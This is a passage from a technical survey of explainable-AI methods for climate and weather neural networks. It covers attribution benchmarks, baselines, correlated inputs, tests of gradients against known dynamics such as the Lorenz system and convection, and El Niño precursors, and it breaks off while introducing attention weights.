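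Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, did this for climate data, and later tests have built on their design. They generated a million artificial maps of sea-surface temperature anomalies, each with 458 grid boxes. The temperatures were random but had the correlations of real monthly observations, so neighbouring boxes tended to be warm together, and distant regions linked by a teleconnection varied together too. Then they invented a regional climate variable that depends on the map through

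$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}).$$

Each $C_i$ is made of straight line segments with random slopes and equals zero when box $i$ is at its average temperature. Neighbouring boxes have similar functions. Because $F$ is the sum of the $C_i$, box $i$ contributes exactly $C_i(x_i)$ relative to an ocean where every box is at its average temperature.

They trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, it explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in $F$, compared with 65% for a linear regression. A less accurate network would have made the test unfair, because the right answers are the correct attributions for $F$. If the network had computed something else, a heat map perfectly faithful to the network would not have matched them.

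The score was the correlation between a heat map and the true contributions. Input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had average scores of about 0.8. The gradient had an average score of about zero, as did *smooth gradient*, which takes the mean of the gradients from many noisy copies of the input.

The zero doesn't mean that the gradient is wrong. Suppose that warming one box raises $F$ by 2 for the first degree and lowers it by 1 for each further degree. At 1.5 degrees the box contributes $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, but its gradient is −1 because further warming lowers $F$. Input times gradient gives $1.5 \times (-1) = -1.5$, which has the wrong sign. Integrated gradients multiplies the input by the average slope over the whole 1.5 degrees, which is 1, and gives the correct value of 1.5. Such sign errors can't have been very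 common in the benchmark, since the two methods scored equally well.

The score of 0.8 is more surprising, because integrated gradients and occlusion would have recovered the true contributions if the network had computed $F$ exactly. In a plain sum, the effect of one box does not depend on the others. The shortfall must therefore come from the network, which predicts $F$ almost perfectly but divides it among the boxes differently. It can do this because neighbouring boxes are so alike that too much weight on one can make up for too little on the next. The effect is stronger in the linear regression, where input times gradient scores only 0.55 on average. Accurate prediction therefore does not guarantee equally accurate attribution, even with a million samples and an explanation method that adds no error of its own.

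The benchmark also showed that the positive-only rule for LRP can present evidence against a prediction as evidence for it, instead of leaving it out as one would expect. In one example, the Atlantic lowered the output, but the map showed it raising the output. This can happen when an input excites one neuron that adds 1 to the output and another that subtracts 3. The input's net effect is −2, but the rule counts only the positive contribution and gives the input a positive score. Mamalakis and colleagues found this confusion of signs throughout the test set, but not when they explained a linear model.

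A plain sum leaves out interactions, such as the one between the Pacific and the jet stream in the toy forecast, so the benchmark doesn't test how well a method handles them. Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that their function may not represent more complex physical problems.

### Convolutional networks

Many networks that take maps as input are *convolutional*, meaning that they slide small filters across the map and so respond to a shape wherever it occurs. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, built a second benchmark for such networks. Each image contains circular and square frames of random size and position, and the network has to decide whether circles or squares cover more area. Compared with a blank image, every pixel of a square counts towards the answer "squares" and every pixel of a circle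 counts against it. After training on 450,000 images, the network classified more than 99% of new images correctly.

The table gives the correlations with the true contributions in both benchmarks. The figures for the shapes come from a few worked examples, but the best and worst methods were the same across many images. Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values by working backwards through the network. The composite form of LRP uses the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers and the basic rule in the later, fully connected layers.

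| Method | Invented ocean climate | Circles and squares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, smooth gradient | about 0 | (not an attribution) |
| Occlusion | 0.8 | (not tested) |
| Input times gradient, basic LRP | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Deep SHAP | (not tested) | 0.5–0.6 |
| Positive-only LRP | about 0.6 in one example, ignoring signs | 0.1–0.2 |
| Composite LRP | (not tested) | 0.8–0.9 |

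Most of the methods that did well on the ocean maps did worse here, partly because of *gradient shattering*. As a network gets deeper, its gradient varies more erratically from pixel to pixel, until a map of the gradient resembles random noise. Every method that multiplies or averages gradients can be affected by this noise. The composite rule gives smooth maps and keeps the signs, which explains its high score.

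I would not conclude from this that composite LRP is the most faithful method, and the shapes themselves suggest why.

The benchmark's reference explanation gives every pixel of a frame equal credit, but a network could tell square frames from circular ones by their corners. A map that faithfully highlighted the corners would then score worse than one that wrongly spread the credit over the whole frame. The noise in the gradient may also reflect real variation in the network's response between neighbouring pixels.

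Mamalakis and colleagues then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer so that all its predictions stayed the same. Climate scientists do something similar when they switch from kelvin to Celsius, or from raw temperatures to anomalies. The frames now had the value 0 and the background −1. Input times gradient, integrated gradients and most forms of LRP gave the inside of the frames a score of zero, although the frames were what the network had to measure. With a baseline of zero, an input of zero always gets a score of zero. Integrated gradients would have produced the same map as before if the baseline had also moved to −1. Deep SHAP's map changed little after the shift.

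They also tried the methods on a climate task, counting *atmospheric rivers*, long narrow bands of moist air, in simulated weather. This network was nearly twice as deep and classified scenes correctly as having "none", "one" or "two or more" 62% of the time. For a scene with two rivers, the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients produced little but noise. Composite LRP and Deep SHAP highlighted the winds near the two rivers that experts had marked. This match is encouraging, but it would show that these two methods explain the network better only if the network relied on the marked areas, and it may use clues from elsewhere in the scene.

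### One temperature and four baselines

The shifted images show that a hidden baseline can change an explanation. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) varied the baseline on purpose in *Carefully choose the baseline*. They used 80 runs of the climate model CESM2, which differ in their natural variability but share the same greenhouse gases and other forcing. A small network had to predict the global temperature averaged over all 80 runs from one run's temperature map for a given year. To do this well, it had to separate the forced warming from that run's natural variability. Its average error was about 0.07 °C.

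For the simulated year 2022 it predicted 15.4 °C. Each baseline gives the method a different quantity to divide.

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Difference to divide | Where the large scores lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Mostly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
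| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline. A researcher who used a zero baseline for one method and an 1850–1880 baseline for the other would see a large disagreement and might attribute it to the methods instead of the baselines.

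Two of the maps show which regions the network uses to measure the warming, but not what caused it. The high latitudes warm strongly between 1850–1880 and 2022 but get very small scores, perhaps because temperatures there vary so much naturally that they are a poor guide to the forced warming. In the comparison with 2025, the tropical Pacific differs greatly between the two years because of natural variability, but its scores are also small. This is consistent with the network having learned to ignore El Niño, as its task required.

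The map for 0 °C is harder to interpret. In a nearly linear network, each score is roughly a weight multiplied by a temperature in Celsius, so warm places score highly partly because of where zero falls on the Celsius scale. A baseline of 0 kelvin would give a different map of the same prediction. This is a simpler explanation than that of Mamalakis and colleagues, who take the map as a sign that the network has learned that heat in the tropics and subtropics keeps the planet above freezing.

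### Correlated inputs

Krell and colleagues used the additive benchmark to study what happens as inputs become more alike. They started with the observed correlations between 460 ocean boxes and strengthened them in steps,

$$\Sigma_i = (1-w_i)\,\Sigma_{i-1} + w_i J,$$

where $\Sigma_i$ is the table of correlations at step $i$, $w_i$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $J$ is a table of ones, which describes an ocean where every box warms and cools in unison. This gave nine artificial oceans. For each ocean they made datasets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million maps, and on each dataset they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. That makes 360 networks.

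Stronger correlation did not lower the average match between the heat maps and the truth. With a dataset of 1,000 maps, the match even improved at first, probably because the stronger correlations made $F$ easier to learn. But the spread grew, sharply so from the sixth ocean onwards. Some explanations were close to the truth and others far from it, although the networks had learned the same task from the same data. With a million maps, the spread nearly disappeared, and the explanations matched the truth at every level of correlation. Enough data can therefore solve the problem unless the inputs are perfectly correlated, as they were in the rain example. Seasonal forecasters rarely have enough data. The North Atlantic Oscillation network, for example, had far fewer independent samples than the smallest dataset here.

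Krell and colleagues found two signs that the spread came from the networks rather than from the explanation methods. First, faithfulness tests, which change some inputs and check whether the output responds as the map predicts, gave similar results however strong the correlation was. Second, SHAP scores for square blocks of neighbouring boxes were nearly the same whether each block was scored as one input or its boxes were scored separately and added up. If correlation had distorted the scores of individual boxes, the two results should have differed.

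Explanations also matched the truth substantially better when grid boxes were grouped into two-by-two blocks than when each box was treated separately. This suggests that the networks differed mostly in which of several neighbouring boxes they used. Grouping loses detail, however, since a two-by-two block on this grid measures more than 2,000 km from north to south. It also doesn't always help. In earlier work on FogNet, a network that predicts coastal fog, Krell and others found that different groupings could give opposite accounts of what the model was doing.

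The most practical result is that the more the networks agreed with one another, the more they agreed with the truth. A scientist who doesn't know the right answer can therefore retrain a network several times and compare the maps. If the maps differ widely, that is a good reason to distrust any one of them as a guide to the climate. Agreement is weaker evidence in practice than in the benchmark, where the inputs include everything that affects $F$. If the inputs omit the real driver but include one good proxy for it, every retrained network may rely on the proxy.

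### Inputs that could not occur

Correlation causes another problem, even for a single network, because occlusion and SHAP mix actual and baseline values, often producing states that could not occur. Integrated gradients instead blends the whole map with the baseline. If the two maps have a storm in different places, the map halfway between them has two half-strength storms. Wind, pressure and temperature also constrain one another in the atmosphere, so changing only one of them breaks the balance.

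A small example shows how much this can matter. Let $a$ and $b$ be the temperature anomalies of two neighbouring boxes that are always equal in the training data, and let the correct forecast be $a$. Training could produce the network

$$f(a,b) = a + 5a(a-b),$$

because the second term is zero whenever $a = b$. For $a = b = 2$ the forecast is 2, which is correct. To score $b$, occlusion sets it to zero and gets $f(2,0) = 22$, so $b$ appears to lower the forecast by 20. With a baseline of zero, SHAP gives 12 to $a$ and −10 to $b$. These scores add up to 2, as they should, but they describe two large opposing effects that never show up in any forecast of a state like those in the training data.

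Integrated gradients also gives 12 and −10 here. Every point on its path is realistic, with $a = b$, but each derivative measures the effect of changing one box while its neighbour stays fixed. All these scores describe $f$ correctly, but they depend on how the network behaves where no data constrained it. Treating the two boxes as one input gives the pair a score of 2, which is the only part of the answer that the training data determined.

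For this reason, Higgs and colleagues suggest changing physically coherent groups of variables together. They also point out that nobody has measured how badly unrealistic inputs distort attributions in full-scale Earth system models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of attribution methods, recommends another remedy, using a second model to generate realistic replacements for the missing values, but adds that the second model then needs to be verified too.

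### Scores without a known answer

Most real applications have no known answer to check an explanation against. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, doubt that a trained network has a single correct explanation, since different methods define different quantities. They trained a fully connected and a convolutional network to identify the decade from a map of simulated annual temperatures, a task that earlier researchers had used to find signs of climate change. For the year 2068, Deep SHAP and basic LRP gave parts of the North Atlantic opposite signs. Both methods used a baseline of zero, so the baseline can't account for the difference. The bent line in the additive benchmark shows how the signs can differ. At 1.5 degrees, the local slope gives −1.5 and the total effect is +1.5.

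To choose between explanation methods, Bommer and colleagues scored them on five properties, relative to a random explanation. Each property is desirable, but an explanation map can have most of them without being informative about the network.

| Property | What the score measures | An uninformative map that would do well |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | How little the map changes when the input changes slightly | The same map every time |
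| Faithfulness | Whether changing highly scored inputs changes the prediction | (depends on the replacement values) |
| Randomization | Whether the map changes when someone scrambles the network's weights or asks about another decade | Fresh random noise |
| Complexity | Whether a few locations hold most of the score | One location chosen at random |
| Localization | Whether high scores fall in a region chosen beforehand | A drawing of that region |

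No method scored best on every criterion. For the fully connected network, all of them scored between 0.85 and 0.93 on robustness, where 1 is perfect, so robustness barely distinguished them. Input times gradient, integrated gradients and basic LRP were the most faithful, with scores of up to about 0.6. The gradient and its smoothed variants were less faithful but changed more when the network's weights were scrambled. Part of the gap in faithfulness follows from the definition, because replacing an input tests its contribution, which a gradient isn't designed to measure.

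Localization scores were low throughout. Bommer and colleagues had chosen the North Atlantic, where a patch of cooling is a recognised feature of climate change, and they acknowledge that the region may have been a poor choice. For any region, a low score may mean either that the explanation method missed it or that the network never used it. Telling these apart requires knowing which regions the network used, which is what the explanation was meant to show.

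For the convolutional network, composite LRP was the most robust method but did worse on faithfulness. It had come first in the earlier test with circles and squares. Bommer and colleagues think it gives up accuracy for maps that are easier to read. Their explanation fits the suspicion that the earlier test rewarded smoothness, although the two studies also used different networks and tasks.

Faithfulness is the most relevant of the five properties, but the usual tests for it give the network impossible inputs. If blanking out the most highly scored part of a temperature map ruins the prediction, the network may have needed that part, or it may respond badly to maps with missing regions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Hooker and others in which this second effect could account for all of a method's apparent faithfulness.

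Robustness may be the wrong criterion for judging explanations. In a chaotic system, or near a threshold, a small change in today's weather can change which features matter for tomorrow's. Higgs and colleagues argue that an unstable explanation may therefore be physically realistic. The bent line has such a threshold at one degree, where its slope changes from 2 to −1. A correct gradient has to jump there, so a method that smoothed out the jump would score higher for robustness but give the wrong slope.

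A network's design can also make a map unstable. In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) added noise to the input of a regional weather network and found that the highlighted areas moved, although the forecast changed by only about 1%. They trace this partly to *max pooling*, a step that passes on only the largest value in each small window. When noise changes which value is largest, the gradient moves to the new value's position. Smooth gradient averages many noisy maps, which blurs features that are in a different place on each map. Their alternative, WassersteinGrad, finds a typical position and shape for the features, and improved on the usual gradient methods in tests of robustness and faithfulness.

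Because the forecast barely changed, this instability more likely comes from the network than from the weather. But the noise was independent at every grid point, unlike real weather, so the experiment doesn't show how much the map would change after a small, realistic change in the input. A robustness score counts instability against a method whether it comes from the network or the atmosphere. Telling the two apart requires independent knowledge of how sensitive the atmosphere is.

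## Tests on physical systems whose equations are known

When scientists know a system's equations, they can calculate its true sensitivity and compare it with a network's gradients. The invented ocean climate also had a known answer, but its output was only a sum of separate contributions from each input. In a physical system, the variables affect one another over time, as they do in the atmosphere.

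Higgs and colleagues used a very small example, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a drastic simplification of convection. It has three variables:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

Roughly, $x$ is how fast and in which direction the fluid turns over, and $y$ and $z$ describe temperature differences within it. Plotted in three dimensions, the state traces a butterfly shape. The state circles one wing for a while, passes through the narrow region in the middle, and sometimes crosses to the other wing. The system is chaotic, so two nearly identical states eventually reach different wings.

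The network received $x$, $y$ and $z$ and had to predict their values 0.25 time units later. It had three hidden layers and trained on most of a 200,000-step simulation. It explained 99.99% of the variance in the part held back for testing.

To find the true sensitivities, take the derivatives of the right-hand sides of the equations:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -10 & 10 & 0 \\ 28-z & -1 & -x \\ y & x & -\tfrac{8}{3} \end{pmatrix}.$$

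This matrix describes how a tiny disturbance changes from one instant to the next. Following such disturbances along the trajectory for 0.25 time units gives a matrix $J$, whose entry $J_{ji}$ is the change in forecast variable $j$ per unit change in starting variable $i$. $J$ comes from the equations alone, without using the network.

The matrix $A$ explains one pattern that Higgs and colleagues found in the network's gradients. In the middle of the butterfly, $x$ and $y$ are both near zero, so a nudge to $z$ has almost no effect on either. A nudge to $x$ or $y$ grows whenever $z$ is below 27, and it can determine which wing the state goes to next. In this region, the network's gradients were largest for $y$, then $x$, and small for $z$. Input times gradient gives low scores to any input near zero, so it scored $x$ and $y$ low here, although this is where they matter most to what happens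 next.

### A separate reference for each family of methods

A gradient and an attribution are different quantities, so no single reference is correct for both. Higgs and colleagues built three references by replacing the network's derivatives with $J$ in the formulas of established explanation methods.

| Explanation methods | Reference calculated from the equations |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $J_{ji}$ |
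| Input times gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | $x_i\,J_{ji}$ |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the average of $J_{ji}$ between the baseline $x'$ and the state $x$ |

Meteorologists have long used the reference in the first row. The other two references are new, and Higgs and colleagues avoid presenting them as established physical quantities.

Each method matched its own reference far better than it matched the other references. The sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The exception was the positive-only rule for LRP, whose signed scores correlated at 0.68 with those of input times gradient, while the two other LRP rules reached 0.95. The direction of an effect was easier to get right. Methods agreed with their own reference on the sign 90–100% of the time and with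 a mismatched one 65–76% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

How much the families of methods differ depends on the baseline. When Higgs and colleagues replaced the average state in the Shapley calculation with real states close to the one they were explaining, the resulting map looked much like a gradient map. With nearby states as the baseline, the Shapley calculation measures the effect of small, realistic changes to the present state, which is close to what a gradient measures.

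The high correlations show that this network's derivatives are not badly wrong everywhere. But each correlation is calculated over the whole butterfly and depends mostly on the largest sensitivities. A network could get those right and still be wrong across the calm parts of the wings.

### Whether explanations are worst where forecasts are best

Higgs and colleagues therefore also compared the explanations with the references state by state. For each state they calculated the *anisotropy* of $J$, which is the ratio of the largest factor by which $J$ stretches a disturbance to the smallest. Anisotropy is high in the middle of the butterfly, where one kind of disturbance grows quickly. They measured error as one minus the *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two sets of numbers have the same pattern, 0 when the patterns are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

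For six of the seven methods, the mismatch with the method's own reference fell as anisotropy rose (rank correlations from −0.46 to −0.80), while the forecast error rose slightly (rank correlation 0.23). Explanations therefore tended to be least physical on the calm wings, where the forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors grow slowly there, so a network's sensitivities can be wrong in many ways and it can still forecast well.

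That explanation is plausible, but the cosine may exaggerate the pattern, because it is easier to satisfy where one direction dominates. Suppose that the true response is to stretch one disturbance by 10 and leave another unchanged, and that the network gets the first right but reverses the sign of the second:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat J = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \cos = \frac{100-1}{101} \approx 0.98.$$

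If the 10 in both matrices becomes a 1, as in a calm region, the cosine falls to 0 even though the network makes exactly the same mistake about the second disturbance. Some of the apparent improvement in the middle of the butterfly could come from this arithmetic.

High anisotropy can't account for all of the agreement, though, because a network that stretched the wrong disturbance by a factor of 10 would score only about 0.2. When Higgs and colleagues compared attributions with the plain sensitivity reference, high anisotropy did not reduce the mismatch. So the network has learned the dominant response in the middle of the butterfly. It is unclear whether it has learned the weaker responses any better there than on the wings, and finding out would require comparing each direction separately.

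The link with forecast skill is also weaker than it sounds. If anisotropy were the only connection between the two kinds of error, their correlation would be only about −0.1 to −0.2. A good forecast from this network is therefore weak evidence for or against its explanation matching the physics.

### Why accurate forecasts leave the gradients free

Training usually penalises errors in a network's output, but a function with a small error can have a large error in its gradient. Adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a forecast changes it by at most 0.01 but changes its gradient by up to 10. Trained networks are seldom that jagged, but the usual training procedure doesn't rule out milder versions.

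Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, measured the consequences on the same Lorenz equations using *Lyapunov exponents*, the average rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink. The Lorenz system has three: about 0.9 in the direction where disturbances grow, 0 along the trajectory, and about −14.5 in a direction where they shrink very fast. Networks trained on forecasts alone got the positive exponent roughly right and the negative one badly wrong, although the best of them had an average error under 5% in the system's rates of change.

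This mistake would barely affect a cosine score, because a disturbance in the shrinking direction falls to about 3% of its original size over the 0.25 time units that Higgs and colleagues used. That direction still matters because it determines how quickly a disturbed system returns to normal. One of the networks that Park and colleagues trained drifted into long-run behaviour that the real equations almost never produce.

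They then trained networks to match the true system's derivatives as well as its states. For a simple fully connected network, the combined error in the three exponents fell from 9.7 to 0.01, while its accuracy on individual steps stayed about the same. Its long-run behaviour also became realistic. The derivatives constrained the sensitivities, which the forecasts alone had left undetermined.

Lack of variety in the training data is probably part of the reason. Lorenz trajectories stay very close to a thin surface, so the data contain little information about what happens to a state pushed off it. The two ocean boxes that always had equal temperatures posed the same problem. But Park and colleagues found that adding states off the surface did not correct the long-run statistics, so more variety may not be enough by itself.

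Realistic long-run behaviour does not guarantee that a model has learned the underlying equations either. Park and colleagues also trained a generative model, which learns to produce typical states of the system. It reproduced the distribution of Lorenz states well, but its shrinking exponent was about −11.8 and it did not approximate the equations well. The equivalent for a climate emulator would be a realistic climate with the wrong response to a disturbance.

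Researchers in data assimilation, who combine forecasts with observations, ran into the problem earlier because their algorithms need gradients. In *Improving Machine Learning Surrogate Models for Variational Data Assimilation Using Derivative Information* (2021), Chennault, Popov and colleagues trained very small networks on 500 steps of the Lorenz system. The table gives the networks' errors on new states.

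| What the network trained on | Forecast error | Gradient error |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts only | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Forecasts and the full derivative matrix | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Forecasts and the derivative in one random direction per state | 0.44 | 1.12 |

Training with the full matrix improved both the forecasts and the gradients. The version in the last row, which takes less compute, improved the forecasts a little but made the gradients worse. Better forecasts can therefore come with worse gradients even when training includes some information about derivatives. This matters for larger systems, where calculating the full matrix is usually infeasible.

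### Four networks and a convecting fluid

In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) moved from three variables to a system closer to a weather map, a simulated fluid between a hot plate below and a cold plate above. Warm plumes rise and cool fluid sinks, forming rotating cells. The two-dimensional simulation records temperature and velocity on a grid of 128 by 64 points.

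Chen and colleagues trained four networks on the same 50 simulations, with the same error measure and training schedule. FNO and AFNO process the flow as a combination of waves. Swin Transformer uses attention within small windows that shift from layer to layer. IFactFormer-RB, which the team adapted for this problem, uses a form of attention along one grid axis at a time. Each network learned to predict the next stored state and then ran on its own output for 100 steps.

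All four models forecast 20 new simulations well. Their average error stayed below about 12% of the size of the true fields throughout, and IFactFormer-RB's stayed below 6%.

To test the gradients, Chen and colleagues calculated how the average temperature in a small box of the fluid 20 steps ahead depended on the temperature and velocity everywhere at each earlier step. They used backpropagation for each network and the adjoint for the simulation. The adjoint was well suited to this comparison because it belonged to the same simulation that had produced the training data. When researchers compare an AI weather model with the adjoint of a separate physics-based model, differences in resolution or in the processes represented can also cause a mismatch.

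The adjoint's map makes physical sense. Twenty steps before the target time, the sensitive area is a long band upstream of the box, on the edge of a plume that later moves into the box. As the target time approaches, the band contracts towards the box. IFactFormer-RB reproduced this sequence. Swin Transformer broke the band into patches of opposite sign, so that warming one spot raised the forecast and warming the spot next to it lowered it.

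| Network | Rank as a forecaster | Cosine similarity to the adjoint | Gradient error relative to the adjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | about 2 |

The last column divides the size of the error by the size of the adjoint's own map. A completely blank map would score exactly 1, so on this measure three of the four networks did worse than no map at all. Their maps do contain some information, since a cosine of 0.3 over thousands of grid points is well above what random noise would give. The trouble is partly one of strength. If a map is $r$ times as strong as the adjoint's and has cosine similarity $c$ with it, its relative error $E$ satisfies

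$$E^2 = 1 + r^2 - 2rc.$$

With $E = 2$ and $c = 0.3$, $r$ is about 2. The figures are averages, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that the gradients of FNO and Swin Transformer were about twice as strong as they should have been and mostly in the wrong places.

Swin Transformer is the most telling case because its forecasts ranked second. Chen and colleagues also checked a more physical measure of the forecasts, the total heat that the fluid carried from the hot plate to the cold one, and on this Swin Transformer eventually fell behind AFNO. That gave some warning, but a total for the whole fluid could not have shown which dependencies were wrong.

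A sceptic might suspect the gradients instead of the networks. A gradient describes only infinitesimal changes, and earlier tests showed how noisy it can become in a deep network. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by disturbing the starting state by finite amounts and running both the simulation and the networks again. Three comparisons came out of it:

- The adjoint predicted the simulation's response well, except for the largest disturbances. The disturbances were therefore mostly small enough for a gradient to be a fair description.
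- Each network's gradient predicted that network's own response well. The gradients were faithful.
- The networks' responses differed from the simulation's by much more than the adjoint's predictions did. IFactFormer-RB came closest, followed by AFNO, FNO and Swin Transformer.

The maps described the networks correctly, but three of the four networks represented the fluid incorrectly. Better explanation methods would not have helped. These errors also matter in practice because forecasters often run a model many times from slightly different starting states to estimate how uncertain a forecast is. If a network responds wrongly to small differences, the uncertainty estimate will be wrong even if each individual forecast is good.

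The reason IFactFormer-RB did so much better is unknown. Chen and colleagues suggest that its design preserves connections across the whole fluid, while attention within windows fragments them. They call this a hypothesis because the networks may also have differed in size, the smoothness of their internal functions and how training went.

### From small systems to weather models

These experiments provide several examples of networks that forecast well but have learned the wrong sensitivities, so we can't conclude from good forecasts alone that a network has learned the right ones. We can't estimate from toy systems how often, or how badly, that inference fails for an operational weather model.

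Gradients are probably less reliable in larger models. The Lorenz system, which Higgs and colleagues call "a best case", has three variables, and its training data cover nearly every situation the network will be given. A global weather model has millions of correlated inputs, so there are many more directions in which the data do little to constrain the gradient.

Operational models could also benefit from being much larger and from training on far more varied data than 50 simulations of one fluid at one setting. Some train on forecasts of several steps, which could help by penalising a wrong response that spoils the later steps. AFNO was the basis of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, and Pangu-Weather uses a relative of Swin Transformer. But the ranking of designs in the convection test may depend on the fluid and on the particular training runs, so it is weak evidence about either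 weather model.

The small systems also differ from the atmospheric case in that their equations describe them exactly, so any mismatch with the adjoint is an error in the network. An atmospheric model only approximates the atmosphere, so a network that disagrees with its adjoint could in principle be right.

### El Niño without an adjoint

Many climate problems have no suitable adjoint. Chen and colleagues studied one of these problems using CTEFNet, an existing neural network that predicts El Niño. It takes twelve months of maps of nine quantities, including sea-surface temperature and wind stress, and predicts the Niño 3.4 index, which is the average temperature anomaly in a region of the central Pacific, for each of the next 24 months. It was trained on simulations from 18 climate models, and its forecasts have useful skill up to 20 months ahead.

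They calculated the gradients for 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021 and averaged them. They checked the gradients against three indirect criteria instead of an adjoint, and all three were met. The gradients were consistent across events, predicted the network's response to finite disturbances, and agreed with what scientists know about El Niño.

*Consistency across events* is the least informative check. All 11 maps come from one network with one set of weights, so they should resemble one another. In a linear network, the gradient would be identical for every event, whatever the network had learned. The check rules out a pattern that comes from one extreme event, and the main features remained when Chen and colleagues left out 1982–83, 1997–98 and 2015–16 one at a time. Comparing separately trained networks, as Krell and colleagues did with artificial oceans, would be a stricter test.

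For La Niña, the cold counterpart of El Niño, the gradients had broadly the opposite sign. That makes sense if the calculation measured the strength of the cooling, but it is odd if the calculation used the same temperature index for both phases, because a warmer eastern Pacific should raise the index in either one.

The *response to finite disturbances* agreed closely with the gradients, which is good evidence that the gradients are faithful to CTEFNet but no evidence about the ocean. All four convection networks passed the same check, including the two whose gradients had a cosine similarity of only 0.3 with the true gradients. A linear regression fitted only to spurious correlations would pass both this criterion and the previous one perfectly.

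The argument therefore depends almost entirely on agreement with known physics. In the Pacific, this agreement is impressive. From about nine months ahead, the forecast responds to warmth in the east and to westerly wind, as expected from the Bjerknes feedback, which scientists have studied since the 1960s. In this feedback, a warm eastern Pacific weakens the trade winds, which lets more warm water flow east, weakening the winds further.

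The gradients also show that a cool North Tropical Atlantic raises the forecast. Chen and colleagues count this as a known precursor too, but its status is much less secure. In *Spurious North Tropical Atlantic precursors to El Niño*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) argue that the cool Atlantic precedes El Niño without helping to cause it. A La Niña in winter cools the North Tropical Atlantic about four months later, in spring. When the Pacific alternates between La Niña and El Niño on a two-year cycle, an El Niño usually follows the next winter, eight months after the Atlantic cools.

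Zhang and colleagues tested this with a climate model in which they imposed a regular El Niño cycle on the Pacific, which the Atlantic therefore could not influence. Atlantic temperature changes still preceded Pacific ones by eight months with a two-year cycle and by about twenty months with a four-year cycle. Across 46 other climate models, the lead was longer in models with longer El Niño cycles (correlation 0.75). The correlation between earlier Atlantic and later Pacific temperatures would thus exist without any Atlantic influence, although these results don't rule out a modest one.

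Other researchers disagree. In *Enhanced joint impact of western hemispheric precursors increases extreme El Niño frequency*, Jo and Ham (2023) treat early spring temperatures in the North Tropical Atlantic as a known trigger of El Niño and expect their influence to grow as the climate warms. In *Disentangling equatorial Atlantic's influence on ENSO since 1980*, Chiu and Keenlyside (2026) report an influence that has stayed robust for 40 years, but it comes from the equatorial Atlantic, a different region.

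CTEFNet's gradients fit either account. If the Atlantic helps cause El Niño, the network has learned a physical process. Otherwise, it may be using spring Atlantic temperatures as an indicator of Pacific temperatures the previous winter. Its inputs also include those Pacific temperatures, but the two carry overlapping information, so the network could have learned to rely on either. The gradients for the Pacific are weak ten to twelve months ahead. This would be expected if the network got the information from the Atlantic, but also if the previous winter mattered little.

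A disputed precursor can thus pass the third criterion because someone has already published a mechanism for it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with established dynamics is not direct validation. Settling the dispute would require experiments on ocean dynamics, such as those in which Chiu and Keenlyside held a climate model's tropical Atlantic to observed temperatures and studied how the Pacific responded.

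## Attention weights as explanations

Gradients and attributions require a second calculation on the trained network. Transformers, the networks behind many AI weather models, compute attention weights whenever they run, so they seem to come with an explanation already. These weights look like a heat map when plotted on a map of the ocean.

A transformer divides its input into *tokens*, which in a weather model are usually patches of the map. From each token $j$ the network computes a *query* $q_j$, a *key* $k_j$ and a *value* $v_j$, all of them lists of numbers. It then updates token $i$ by

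$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The score $s_{ij}$ is high when the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$. The middle formula, called the *softmax*, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The values are the content that the tokens pass along.

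Suppose that a network is updating its token for Seattle, and that each value is a single number.

| Location | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical Pacific | 1.95 | 7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Indian Ocean | 0.69 | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Seattle | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |

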